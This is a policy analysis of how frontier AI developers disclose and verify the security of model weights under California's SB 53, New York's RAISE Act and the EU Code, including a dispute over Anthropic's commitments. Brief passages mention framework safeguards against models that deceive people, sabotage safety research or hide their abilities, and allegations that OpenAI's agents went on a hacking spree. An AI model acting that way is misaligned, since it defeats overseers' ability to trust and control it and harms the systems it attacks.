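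The certificates are the only evidence in the table from people outside the firms, but they provide little evidence of how well a firm would withstand an attack by a state. An ISO 27001 certificate covers a firm's process for managing security risks. In a SOC 2 Type II audit, accountants check whether a firm's controls operated as described over a period of months. Neither requires anyone to try to steal the weights with the resources of an OC4 team. The audits may also cover the systems that handle customer data but not the cluster that trains the next model. Neither OpenAI nor xAI gives the scope of its audits, so readers can't tell which systems were covered.

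xAI names the strongest attackers but describes few defenses. The EU Code requires signatories to plan for criminals and insiders, while xAI adds state-sponsored actors by name. However, it only promises to "maintain a documented Security Goal" and doesn't publish the goal itself. "State-sponsored" is also a wide category. It includes a government's mass phishing campaign, which a firm at SL2 might well withstand, and also an OC5 operation that no developer can withstand today. The controls it lists for weights would fit almost any level, and NIST 800-171 is an American standard for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. One of the three paragraphs in xAI's section on security is about personal data and user content.

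Meta words its security commitments more weakly for more dangerous models. It sorts models into three tiers by how much they could contribute to a catastrophe. For models in the "high" tier, it promises heightened access controls and protections to prevent theft and tampering. For those in the "critical" tier, it promises heightened access controls only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable." Meta may be acknowledging that no firm can yet stop every attacker, but the phrase also lets it cite cost as a reason for leaving its most dangerous models less protected than they could be.

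Another weakness of Meta's promise is that its baseline of controls covers only the frontier models it releases. Meta calls strong security "important" for a dangerous model still in development, but doesn't promise the baseline there. SB 53 focuses instead on "unreleased" weights. xAI refers to model weights without distinction, so its promises cover a model before and after launch. OpenAI mentions weights in general when it introduces its security program, but lists its specific controls under the heading of unreleased weights.

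Reports on individual models could fill some of these gaps, and Meta has committed to include an overview of weight security in each. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), dated July 9, gives little detail about it. Meta couldn't rule out that the model, before mitigations, met its "high" threshold for both chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, a level at which the framework calls for heightened access controls. The report runs to more than 100 pages, but its section on security practices is one short paragraph. Meta describes a "multi-pronged, lifecycle-driven framework" and refers readers to the section on weight security in its report on the previous model, the *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*. Meta doesn't say in the paragraph whether the heightened controls are in place.

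### OpenAI's controls and Google DeepMind's targets

OpenAI describes the protections it has in place but does not say which attackers those protections should stop. Google DeepMind explains how much protection a dangerous model needs, without disclosing how much its own models have.

OpenAI groups its security controls under four headings: unreleased weights, access through software interfaces, insider threats and security assurance. These match four of the five parts of Appendix 4 in the EU Code. OpenAI encrypts weights in storage and in transit, logs access to them and requires more than one person to approve access. It limits how fast anyone can get data through an interface to the weights. It screens employees and contractors, watches for unusual activity, and runs models in isolated environments that restrict outgoing traffic by default. It checks these controls through internal and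 outside assessments, including attempted break-ins.

This list is reasonable, but readers of the Code will learn less from it than its length suggests, because a signatory should have most of these controls anyway. The Code is more precise in places, setting a minimum strength for encryption and an interval for rechecking access, while OpenAI mentions only encryption and "regular review." The items on approval by several people and on certificates are more informative.

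OpenAI leaves out its Security Goal, as the Code permits in a public summary. Its framework has a heading for insiders but doesn't describe any outside attacker. OpenAI also sorts models into three tiers for each of several risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but doesn't assign a security level to any tier. A reader can't tell whether a model that can attack hardened systems on its own gets more protection than one that can only explain published exploits.

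This text alone is not enough to place OpenAI at one level of RAND's scale. Multifactor authentication and logs belong to SL1. Staff screening and monitoring suggest an insider-threat program, which belongs to SL3. Restricting outgoing traffic resembles an SL4 control, but SL4 requires hardware to enforce the limit, and OpenAI doesn't specify how it enforces its own. It also doesn't mention encrypting the weights while a chip is using them, or say how many people can access them. The description would fit an SL2 firm that has begun to address insider threats, or a strong SL3 firm that is working toward SL4. It is consistent with the security reviews reported in December, which put OpenAI at or just below level 3, but it would also have been consistent with a much worse finding.

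Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale explicitly. For each dangerous capability, it recommends a minimum level that the whole industry should apply:

- Level 2+ for models that could substantially help with cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- Level 3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI progress.
- Level 4 for models that can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, at comparable cost.

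Level 2+ is Google DeepMind's own addition. It starts from SL2 and adds measures against insiders and "well-resourced non-state external actors." These measures include dedicated insider-risk teams, checks of training data for tampering and simulated attacks by advanced hacking groups. Both kinds of attacker belong to OC3 on RAND's scale, so level 2+ has nearly the same aim as SL3 despite its lower number, and it's unclear how often the defense should succeed. Google DeepMind also adopts only the goals of RAND's levels, not the lists of controls. This is a fair reading of RAND, which described the lists as informational and not a compliance standard, but it means that "level 3" at Google doesn't guarantee any particular control.

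Google DeepMind also explains why it doesn't recommend more security, which lets readers challenge its reasoning. It reasons that a model that could help with weapons would most help people with low or medium resources, who are unlikely to be able to steal it. This overlooks the possibility that a criminal group or a state could steal the weights and then sell, publish or lose control of them, so that people with fewer resources could get the model without stealing it themselves.

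On cyberattacks, Google DeepMind accepts that well-resourced states may want the model. It argues that stronger security isn't worth the slower innovation it would cause, because society can adapt after a theft, partly through automated defense. This argument depends largely on whether defenders could repair their systems before the thief used the model against them. A large software company might do that within days, but a hospital or a water utility could take far longer.

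Google DeepMind also argues that strong security has limited value unless all developers adopt it, because a thief can take an equally capable model from a firm with weaker security. This is persuasive when several firms have similar models, but much less so for a firm in the lead, whose model the thief can't get elsewhere. Based on this argument, the framework allows Google DeepMind to treat a model's security as adequate, even below the recommended level, if it matches what other developers apply to similar models. If every developer adopted that rule, each could justify its security by pointing to the others, and none would have to improve.

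Unlike OpenAI's list, these targets still let outsiders calculate how far a developer's aims fall short of a recommended level, without knowing anything about its data centers. For a model that could substantially help with cyberattacks, Google DeepMind recommends 2+, which is between one and two levels below the SL4 that *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends for the riskiest internal models. The security gap could be smaller or larger than this shortfall, because Google DeepMind notes that its actual protection may exceed the recommended minimum, and under the exception it may also fall below it.

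### Compliance documents and voluntary policies

Anthropic and OpenAI each keep a voluntary policy alongside the document they wrote to comply with the law. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which dates from 2023, sets out what the company considers best practice, even where that differs from legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) calls its voluntary Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and says that it includes practices beyond those the law requires. A firm may therefore describe its strongest protections in its voluntary policy rather than in the document with legal force.

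SB 53 requires firms to follow their compliance frameworks and justify material changes to them, but these duties probably don't apply to promises made only in a voluntary policy. When Anthropic published its compliance framework, it praised SB 53 because the law "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later." That is true only of the commitments a firm includes in its compliance framework.

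An earlier version of the RSP was much more specific about attackers than any document in the table. The forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* quotes the ASL-3 Security Standard from that version. Under the standard, Anthropic aimed to be "highly protected" against most attempts at theft by criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, its own employees, and state-sponsored programs that use broad, non-targeted techniques. The standard excluded sophisticated or state-compromised insiders.

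This corresponds roughly to OC3 without the most capable insiders. Even if Anthropic had fully met the standard, its security would have been at least one level below what is needed to stop routine state espionage. Readers could work that out because Anthropic had said whom it didn't expect to stop. xAI, by contrast, mentions state-sponsored actors in its promise without saying what kind of operation it means.

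In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections as a precaution, before it had determined that its newest model needed them. The announcement amounted to a public claim that the firm had met a defined security standard, though the accuracy of that claim is disputed. None of the four documents from 2026 contains such a claim.

Several firms weakened their voluntary policies in 2026, but the best-documented changes are to pledges to pause. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approached dangerous thresholds. The index recommends that Anthropic reverse the change it made in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

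Backing away from a commitment to pause can weaken a developer's security even if its written security target stays the same. Suppose a firm finds that its next model needs SL4 protection while its data centers are at SL3. If it has promised to stop until the protection is ready, every month of delay costs it revenue, which gives it a strong reason to pay for the missing controls. If it may continue, the shortfall costs it nothing immediately, so it loses that incentive.

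Version 3.0 of the RSP also introduced regular risk reports. The first is 104 pages long, according to the commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. A report's findings can't block a release. Defenders of this design think it makes the reports more honest, since nobody has to soften a finding to save a launch date. Anthropic also has to explain how the risks have changed when it releases a new model, or within 30 days of creating one for internal use. The voluntary policy could therefore lead Anthropic to describe an internal model, possibly including its security, months before SB 53's transparency report is due.

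Meta's revision is harder to classify. Under the previous version, Meta would stop developing a model in the critical tier and would not release one in the high tier. Now it may develop or deploy such models once it has reduced the risk. However, Meta also broadened these tiers to include models that could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, rather than only those that could "uniquely enable" one. More models should therefore qualify for heightened access controls, but the consequences of qualifying are milder. This comparison is possible because Meta explains both changes in its change log. But the log has no entry between February 2025 and April 2026, while the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) lists a version 1.1 from July 2025.

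Google DeepMind, by contrast, raised its recommended security level to 2+ for models that could help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation, specifically to guard against insiders and non-state attackers. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, welcomes the higher standard but calls the new governance section thin and notes that the framework still depends on the company's own judgment.

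### How outside reviewers scored the documents

The Future of Life Institute's index is the most prominent attempt to grade developers. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from current harms to governance. They used evidence available by June 3, including five companies' answers to a survey. Each expert chose how to weigh the indicators, and the final grades are averages. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each and Meta with a D+. xAI got an F.

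These grades barely measure the security of weights. None of the 37 indicators is named after it. It comes up mainly under "Risk Treatment," one of four indicators in the area of safety frameworks, where the institute compared firms' policies with the EU Code's commitments on safety measures and cybersecurity. If the experts had weighted every area equally, and every indicator within each area equally, Risk Treatment would make up 1/4 × 1/6, or about 4 percent, of the overall grade, and security is only part of it. Military contracts are a separate indicator, so a firm could lose points for working with an army even if the army's requirements had led it to build better-defended data centers.

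The narrower grade for safety frameworks is more relevant. Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. But this grade covers how firms identify, analyze, treat and govern risks of every kind, so a firm can do well by describing its biological tests carefully. OpenAI published its framework six days before the evidence deadline, but xAI published its current one almost four weeks after it, so xAI's D doesn't take into account its promise to plan for state-sponsored attackers.

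The survey could have supplied facts that the documents lack, but none of its four parts is devoted to information security. They cover whistleblowing, outside testing of models, internal deployment, and safety practices and teams. From this material, the experts could judge whether a framework has clear thresholds or an independent audit, and the index criticizes the industry on both points. They could not tell whether someone could copy the weights.

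Before SB 53 took effect, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 frameworks in more detail and produced a similar ranking. It used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent and Cohere lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. The study assessed risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance, the same four headings that the Future of Life Institute uses for safety frameworks. Because of this overlap, their agreement that Anthropic ranks first is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent methods would be. The low scores do show that firms leave out much of what other dangerous industries would be expected to write down.

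METR's simpler comparison identifies which elements the policies have in common. It shows that in 11 of 12 policies, the developer accepts some responsibility for protecting its weights. But a firm that mentions encryption in one sentence and a firm that sets RAND levels for each capability both count as addressing weight security, so the comparison doesn't distinguish between them.

### Whether the documents support a ranking

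The four documents can't support a ranking of the firms because there is no question that all four firms answer in comparable terms. The order depends on what is compared, with xAI first for naming strong attackers, Google DeepMind for stating security levels, and OpenAI for listing controls and certificates. Meta is last or close to last on all three, but this reflects what its framework says, not how secure the company is. Its data centers might be better defended than xAI's, and readers couldn't tell from either document.

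Judging firms' security by how much they disclose would be risky even if they all answered the same questions, because a well-defended firm has reasons to stay vague and a poorly defended one can still write a long list of controls. Disclosure and security are probably somewhat related, since a firm that has never decided which attackers to plan for can't easily name them. But the connection is too weak to justify ranking one leading developer above another when the best outside estimates put them within about a level of each other.

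The documents became somewhat more informative after SB 53 took effect, though Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all already had published policies in force in late 2025. Since then, Google DeepMind has added the attackers and example measures for level 2+, OpenAI has published its list of controls, and Meta has promised an overview of weight security with each model report. The 2026 frameworks still omit the security level achieved, test results, staffing and spending.

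The improvement may be due more to the EU Code than to SB 53. The revisions came between April and June, shortly before EU enforcement began in August, and they follow the Code closely. OpenAI uses the headings of the Code's Appendix 4, and xAI adopts the Code's term "Security Goal." xAI's December 2025 framework discussed two major categories of risk, while the June version has four and cites the Code for them. Google DeepMind's level 2+ addresses insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, the two groups that the Code requires every signatory's goal to include. Most of the new detail is on topics the Code specified, whereas California asked firms to describe their security in their own words.

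## How an outsider can check whether the statements are true

Developers write their own frameworks and reports, so outsiders need a way to check them. The main checks are legal penalties for false statements and broken commitments, reports from employees, security certificates and independent reviews. None of these yet lets the public confirm that a developer has reached a particular security level. Penalties make lying riskier, but they don't show how secure a firm's servers are. The best evidence comes from outside experts who try to steal the model weights, but neither the two state laws nor the EU Code requires firms to publish their findings.

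### Penalties for false statements and broken promises

California's SB 53 has two rules relevant to what firms write about security. First, a large developer must comply with its own framework. Second, no frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or its management of that risk, and a large developer may not make one about its compliance with its framework. New York's RAISE Act has both rules.

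The ban on false statements exempts any statement a firm made in good faith that was reasonable under the circumstances, but the duty to comply with the framework has no such exemption. Suppose a firm writes in its framework that it encrypts every stored copy of its weights, but an engineer has forgotten an unencrypted copy on a test server. The firm hasn't lied, so it probably hasn't broken the ban on false statements, but it has broken its own framework and could face a penalty for that.

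The good-faith exemption matters because many security failures come from ignorance. If the firm in the example had known about the forgotten copy, it would presumably have deleted it. The ban therefore gives outsiders some reason to think that a firm believes its security statements, but much less reason to think that the statements are true.

The ban goes further than the duty to comply in that it covers any statement about managing catastrophic risk, including one in a blog post or a voluntary policy. A firm can probably abandon a promise in its voluntary policy without penalty, but it can't lawfully claim to be keeping the promise when it knows it isn't.

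Each violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million, depending on its severity, or up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York. For a firm with annual revenue of $500 million, the smallest that counts as large, $1 million is 0.2 percent of that revenue. Neither legislature said what counts as one violation, so it is unclear whether a copy that stays unencrypted for a year is one violation or 365.

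A fine alone gives a firm a financial reason to keep a promise only if

cost of keeping the promise < chance of a penalty × size of the penalty.

Suppose a security control costs $20 million a year, and the state would catch and fine a firm that lacked it one time in ten. The expected fine is $100,000, far less than the control costs. These figures are invented, but the chance of a penalty is probably low for most security promises, because a missing control leaves no public trace. If the state did catch a firm, the firm would also lose some of its customers' trust, which might cost it more than the fine.

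The fines are therefore too small to make firms keep expensive promises, but they add to firms' incentive to promise little. A firm can also withdraw a promise it no longer expects to keep, as long as it publishes and justifies the change.

Liability makes a statement more credible to an outsider only if the statement is specific enough to be false. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), its report on introducing the ASL-3 standard, makes the unusually specific claim that 5.2 percent of employees worked on "security and security-adjacent roles." If Anthropic published such a figure today, deliberately misstating it could be unlawful, although the company would have some latitude in deciding which roles count as "security-adjacent." A statement like "We take security seriously" carries no comparable legal risk, so the law doesn't make it more credible.

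### Whether the state enforces published commitments

Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties in either state, and New York's law expressly rules out private lawsuits under the act. A researcher or customer who thinks a firm has violated its framework can do little more than complain.

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. For such models, the framework called for safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project said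 OpenAI didn't appear to have put those safeguards in place before the launch.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI had concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgment that the model lacked this autonomy, though it said it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified its rules before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous.

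The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. Ten months later, no penalty or official finding about the release appears to be public. Outsiders can't tell whether the state rejected the accusation, is still examining it or never took it up. OpenAI's reading may have been correct, but the case shows how much a firm gains from writing the rules that bind it. The firm interprets them first, and any ambiguity helps it argue that its statements about compliance were reasonable.

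In September the Midas Project made a second accusation, which is easier to check. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises to assign each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published no tiers for its next three major releases, including GPT-6 Astra. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under its Preparedness Framework, which has no assessment of loss of control. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with the law. If it assigned the tiers but didn't publish them, its transparency reports may be incomplete, since SB 53 requires a summary of the results of assessments under the framework. If it never assigned them, it seems to have broken the framework itself.

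In both cases, the watchdog found the alleged violation by comparing public documents. That method rarely works for security. OpenAI states that more than one person must approve access to its weights, but if an engineer copied them without approval, readers of a system card could not tell.

The state can demand documents that the public can't. At the end of September, Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into the Hugging Face hack (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November he sued the company, alleging that it knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). In the suit, he calls OpenAI a public nuisance and accuses it of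 making deceptive safety claims (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), the suit also alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information," some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. Johnson's account doesn't mention SB 53. The case is undecided, and it concerns hacking by OpenAI's agents, not theft of its weights. But if the allegations are accurate, even a state with subpoena power may have to go to court to learn much more than the public knows.

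### What employees can report

Employees know facts about security that firms leave out of their documents, such as how many colleagues can copy the weights and which controls people routinely bypass. SB 53 lets some employees report such facts to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the firm with the power to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals either a violation of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

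This condition makes the protection depend partly on how specific the firm's framework is. Suppose a security engineer discovers that 1,000 people can copy the weights. If the firm has promised a limit of 50, the engineer can report a violation. If it has promised only "appropriate access controls," the engineer has the much harder task of arguing that the practice creates a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. A vague framework therefore makes it harder for staff to report the firm, as well as for the attorney general to act against it.

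The protection is strong for those who qualify. An employee who sues over a dismissal must show that the report contributed to it. The firm must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. If the employee wins, a court can also order the firm to pay their legal fees.

But the provisions cover only employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. They leave out contractors, the staff of cloud companies that host the weights, and a researcher who happens to notice an unguarded copy. California's general whistleblower law may still protect that researcher for reporting a suspected violation. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. In the EU, people can report through the AI Office's own channel.

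SB 53 also requires large developers to let covered employees raise concerns anonymously inside the firm. The firm must update the employee every month on its investigation and share the concerns and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. This could make the ban on false statements easier to enforce, because a firm whose directors have read that a control doesn't work will have trouble arguing that it claimed otherwise in good faith.

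The public will learn little directly from these reports. They are exempt from California's public records law, and from January 2027 the attorney general will publish only anonymized and aggregated information about them. The state could learn more about the security level a firm has achieved from one credible report than from the firm's whole framework, but outsiders would probably hear of the report only if the state took the firm to court.

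### What security certificates show

A firm has to let an outside auditor examine its controls to get a certificate. Anthropic lists four certificates in its ASL-3 report: SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001, CSA STAR Level 2 (cloud security) and ISO 42001 (management of AI systems). OpenAI and xAI cite some of the same. Such certificates are weak evidence that a firm can withstand an attack by a state, partly because the firm decides much of what the auditor examines.

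In a SOC 2 audit, an accounting firm tests controls against criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The developer hires the auditor and writes the description of the system under review, so it can leave out the cluster where it trains its next model. Every SOC 2 audit covers security, but the developer chooses whether to add topics such as confidentiality and privacy.

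The auditor then checks samples of records. Suppose a developer states that a second person approves every request for access to the weights. The auditor picks 25 of the year's 2,000 requests at random and finds an approval for each. At 95 percent confidence, up to 11 percent of requests (more than 200) could still have gone through without approval. The larger problem is that a hacker who copies the weights doesn't file a request, so the theft can't appear in the sample.

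ISO 27001 also leaves the main choices to the firm. The firm sets the scope, assesses its own risks and decides which of the standard's 93 reference controls apply, giving reasons for any it leaves out. An outside certifier checks every year whether the firm follows this process. The standard doesn't specify an attacker that every firm must be able to stop, so a firm that judges defense against foreign intelligence services to be beyond its means can document that decision and still be certified.

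Anthropic held all four certificates while its ASL-3 standard left sophisticated insiders and targeted attacks by states out of scope. None of the certificates required it to defend against either threat, so an outsider who knew only about the certificates could not tell a firm at SL3 from one at SL4.

An outsider can learn more from a missing certificate than from one a developer holds. A large developer that couldn't pass a SOC 2 audit would probably lack some basic controls, so it would be unlikely to reach even the middle of RAND's scale. The full SOC 2 report is much more useful than knowing that a firm has one, because it defines the system under review and lists the tests that failed. Firms usually share it only under a confidentiality agreement, so a large customer can often learn more than the public. The customer should first check whether the system in the report includes the machines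 that hold the model weights.

### Independent audits and attempted break-ins

An independent reviewer who can choose what to examine avoids the main weakness of certificates. *Trust but Verify* describes SB 53 as trusting firms to design and disclose their own practices while empowering government bodies to verify their claims. It also concludes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing AI. Verification of security claims is largely missing, because SB 53 doesn't require an outsider to examine a developer's defenses.

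Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027 and is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups SB 315 with the California and New York laws as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. An auditor under such a law would naturally check whether a firm follows its own framework, as the audit that New York dropped would have done.

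Such an audit would cover cybersecurity only as far as the framework does, so a firm that had promised little could pass easily. Unless the public could see at least a summary of the findings, the audits would help Illinois officials but not other outsiders.

The EU Code asks for security testing in Appendix 4.5 but requires outside validation only where a firm's own expertise is inadequate. Outside reviewers are useful mainly because they have no stake in the result, but the Code treats them as a substitute for in-house skill. The developers with the most skilled security staff also tend to have the model weights that states want most, so the Code lets firms skip outside review where it would be most valuable.

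The most direct check is to hire people to try to steal the weights. One success proves that a route is open to attackers of the same class as the testers, but failures prove much less. Dean, for example, counts a level as reached if the firm has a 95 percent chance of holding off the attacker. To show this by testing alone, at 95 percent confidence, the firm would have to survive 59 independent attempts in a row, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. If each attempt cost $10 million, RAND's ceiling for an OC4 operation, the tests would cost $590 million.

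No firm is likely to pay for that, so a reviewer has to combine a few attempted break-ins with an inspection of networks, buildings and access lists. The result is an expert judgment, but it is much better informed than one based on a framework. The December reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have produced ratings of this kind, but outsiders can't count on a newspaper to report such ratings every year.

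### The dispute over Anthropic's security commitments

The forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* shows how far a careful outsider can get without such a review. Its author, Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, published it in November 2025, after sending Anthropic a similar version a month or two earlier. Habryka's starting point is that a developer's weights can be no more secure than the data centers it rents, which is the minimum rule applied to cloud companies. The argument has four premises:

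1. Under the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic promised to be "highly protected" against most attempts at theft by corporate espionage teams, including teams at the companies that host its models.
2. Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold the weights in many ordinary data centers.
3. A senior executive at one of these companies could give such a team almost unlimited physical access to the machines.
4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights without much difficulty.

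If all four are true, Anthropic was not keeping its promise.

The first premise depends on how one reads the standard's exclusions. They cover "sophisticated insiders" and about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can develop attacks using unknown software flaws. Habryka argued that a cloud company's staff aren't Anthropic's insiders, and that people with physical access to the machine don't need unknown flaws.

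The evidence for the second premise is good, because customers can use Anthropic's Claude models in many of the cloud companies' regions, and the weights have to be nearby. The claim that those data centers have no special protection is less certain. The third premise is an inference about what an executive could arrange, such as altering access logs or redirecting a new server's traffic to another machine. For the fourth, Habryka cited Anthropic's report on protecting a model while it runs on someone else's hardware, and argued that most of the report's recommendations weren't yet standard practice.

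Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extended its ASL-3 protections to all cloud environments and had made no exceptions, but that it couldn't discuss specific partners. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that a May 14, 2025 update addressed the concern by excluding sophisticated insiders. Anthropic declared the standard active that same month.

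A second employee, Holden Karnofsky, also considered the scenario out of scope and doubted that cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners. Karnofsky argued that "insider" naturally includes people at other firms who have authorized access, and cited a definition from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Habryka thought almost nobody outside Anthropic would read the word that way. Habryka estimated that a broad reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the promise, while readers would expect it to exclude 50 to 100.

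The standard doesn't make clear how it treats workers at cloud providers. Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider by access to "systems that process model weights," which could include a technician in an Amazon data center, but it lists only "internal employees" among the groups it covers. Karnofsky had understood "sophisticated insider" to mean someone with authorized access to the weights themselves, and could not explain why the definition was worded differently.

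That answer resolved much of the disagreement about what the words meant. Few people at a cloud company have authorized access to the weights, so on Karnofsky's reading the promise covers everyone else there, including those who can physically reach the machines. Karnofsky had the impression that Anthropic was well protected against these people, but didn't know all the details of how it had vetted its partners' controls. Habryka thought they could probably get the weights if an executive helped. The remaining disagreement was mostly factual and concerned premises 3 and 4.

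Anthropic's report partly answers it. The company requires its hosting partners to have equivalent security controls, including audit logs, penetration tests, insider threat protections and access approval. Many of these controls work less well against someone with physical access to the machine and an executive who can alter the logs. The list doesn't include keeping the weights encrypted while a chip processes them, which would make that attack much harder. So Habryka showed that the public had no good evidence that Anthropic was keeping this promise, but the evidence doesn't support the stronger conclusion that Anthropic was "probably" breaking it.

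Anthropic could have come close to settling the dispute by giving testers the physical access of a cloud company's technicians, along with a cooperative manager, and recording whether they got the weights. If they succeeded, premise 4 would be true, while failure by several capable teams would make it doubtful. Knowing whether the weights stay encrypted during use on partners' machines, and whether the partner can get the keys, would be a weaker substitute.

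None of the current duties would reliably reveal the result of such a test. If "unreleased" in SB 53 is read narrowly, a firm could leave out a model that customers already use through a cloud company. Even on the broad reading, the firm wouldn't have to discuss its hosts separately or report any test. New York's demand for detail might lead a firm to mention encryption during use. The EU's AI Office should learn about that encryption from the Model Report, but it would see a test result only if a shareable outside review included it or officials asked for it.

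SB 53's ban on false statements might not help either. Anthropic declared the standard active before the law took effect. If it repeated the claim today, the ban would apply, but the company could argue that it had interpreted "insider" reasonably and in good faith. It might win that argument even if a cloud company's technicians could copy the weights.

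## Estimating the gap in security levels and in money

SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU Code do not require developers to publish what they spend on security. To estimate the security gap in money, an outsider has to collect figures from documents that firms wrote for other purposes, mostly for investors, and make assumptions where figures are missing. The resulting estimate is very wide, running from $250 million to $4.8 billion for a hypothetical developer whose disclosures resemble those of real ones. Learning the developer's security level narrows this range less than one might expect, partly because the highest level has no reliable public price.

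### What securities filings contain

Among leading developers, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are listed companies, and Google DeepMind is part of one, Alphabet. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, adopted rules that require such companies to describe every year how they identify and manage material cybersecurity risks, whether they use outside assessors, and how their directors and managers oversee this work. They must also publicly report an incident's nature, scope, timing and impact within four business days of concluding that it is material.

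The second duty could reveal thefts that the state laws miss. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, even if it hurts nobody. A listed developer might therefore have to announce a foreign state's silent theft of its weights, which it normally wouldn't have to report under SB 53. A firm that sells little except access to its models would struggle to argue that the theft of its best model was immaterial. Alphabet could argue this more easily because it earns most of its revenue from advertising. The US attorney general can also delay a report that would endanger national security or public safety, and a theft by a foreign intelligence service is an obvious candidate for such a delay.

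The annual descriptions are less useful for measuring the gap. A single description covers Alphabet's advertising systems, its email service and the machines that hold Gemini's weights. The rules don't require companies to disclose their security budget, staff numbers or the attackers they plan for. As under SB 53, companies also have a reason to stay vague, in this case because investors can sue over false statements.

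Still, such text can be informative. Florackis, Louca and colleagues, in *Cybersecurity Risk* (2023), compared the cybersecurity warnings of US-listed companies with those of companies that had been hacked. The closer a company's wording was to that of the hacked companies, the more likely it was to suffer an attack later. The warnings they studied predate the 2023 rules, so the result doesn't show whether the newer descriptions are informative or boilerplate. A score of this kind also works by sorting thousands of companies, so it can't be used to determine whether one developer could protect its weights from an OC4 operation.

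Some developers without listed shares have also started to file. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which an American company files before first selling shares to the public, is dated October 26. NPR's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public* reports that SpaceX, identified as xAI's owner in Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), has also filed financial information for a listing. Primack's *Anthropic files for its IPO* (2026) noted that OpenAI seemed likely to follow later.

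An S-1 gives figures for the whole company. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an article in The Register, which reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026. Its operating costs were therefore about $17.0 billion, but these figures show only that its security spending was no more than that. Accounting rules don't require a company to report security spending on its own line. A security engineer's salary may be counted under research, a guard's salary under administration, and the cost of an encrypted server as part of a cloud provider's bill.

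The accounts are better evidence of what Anthropic could afford. Anthropic reports on its investor page that it had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its funds on hand at $131 billion and its commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic could afford a large security program, although the program would compete with those commitments for money.

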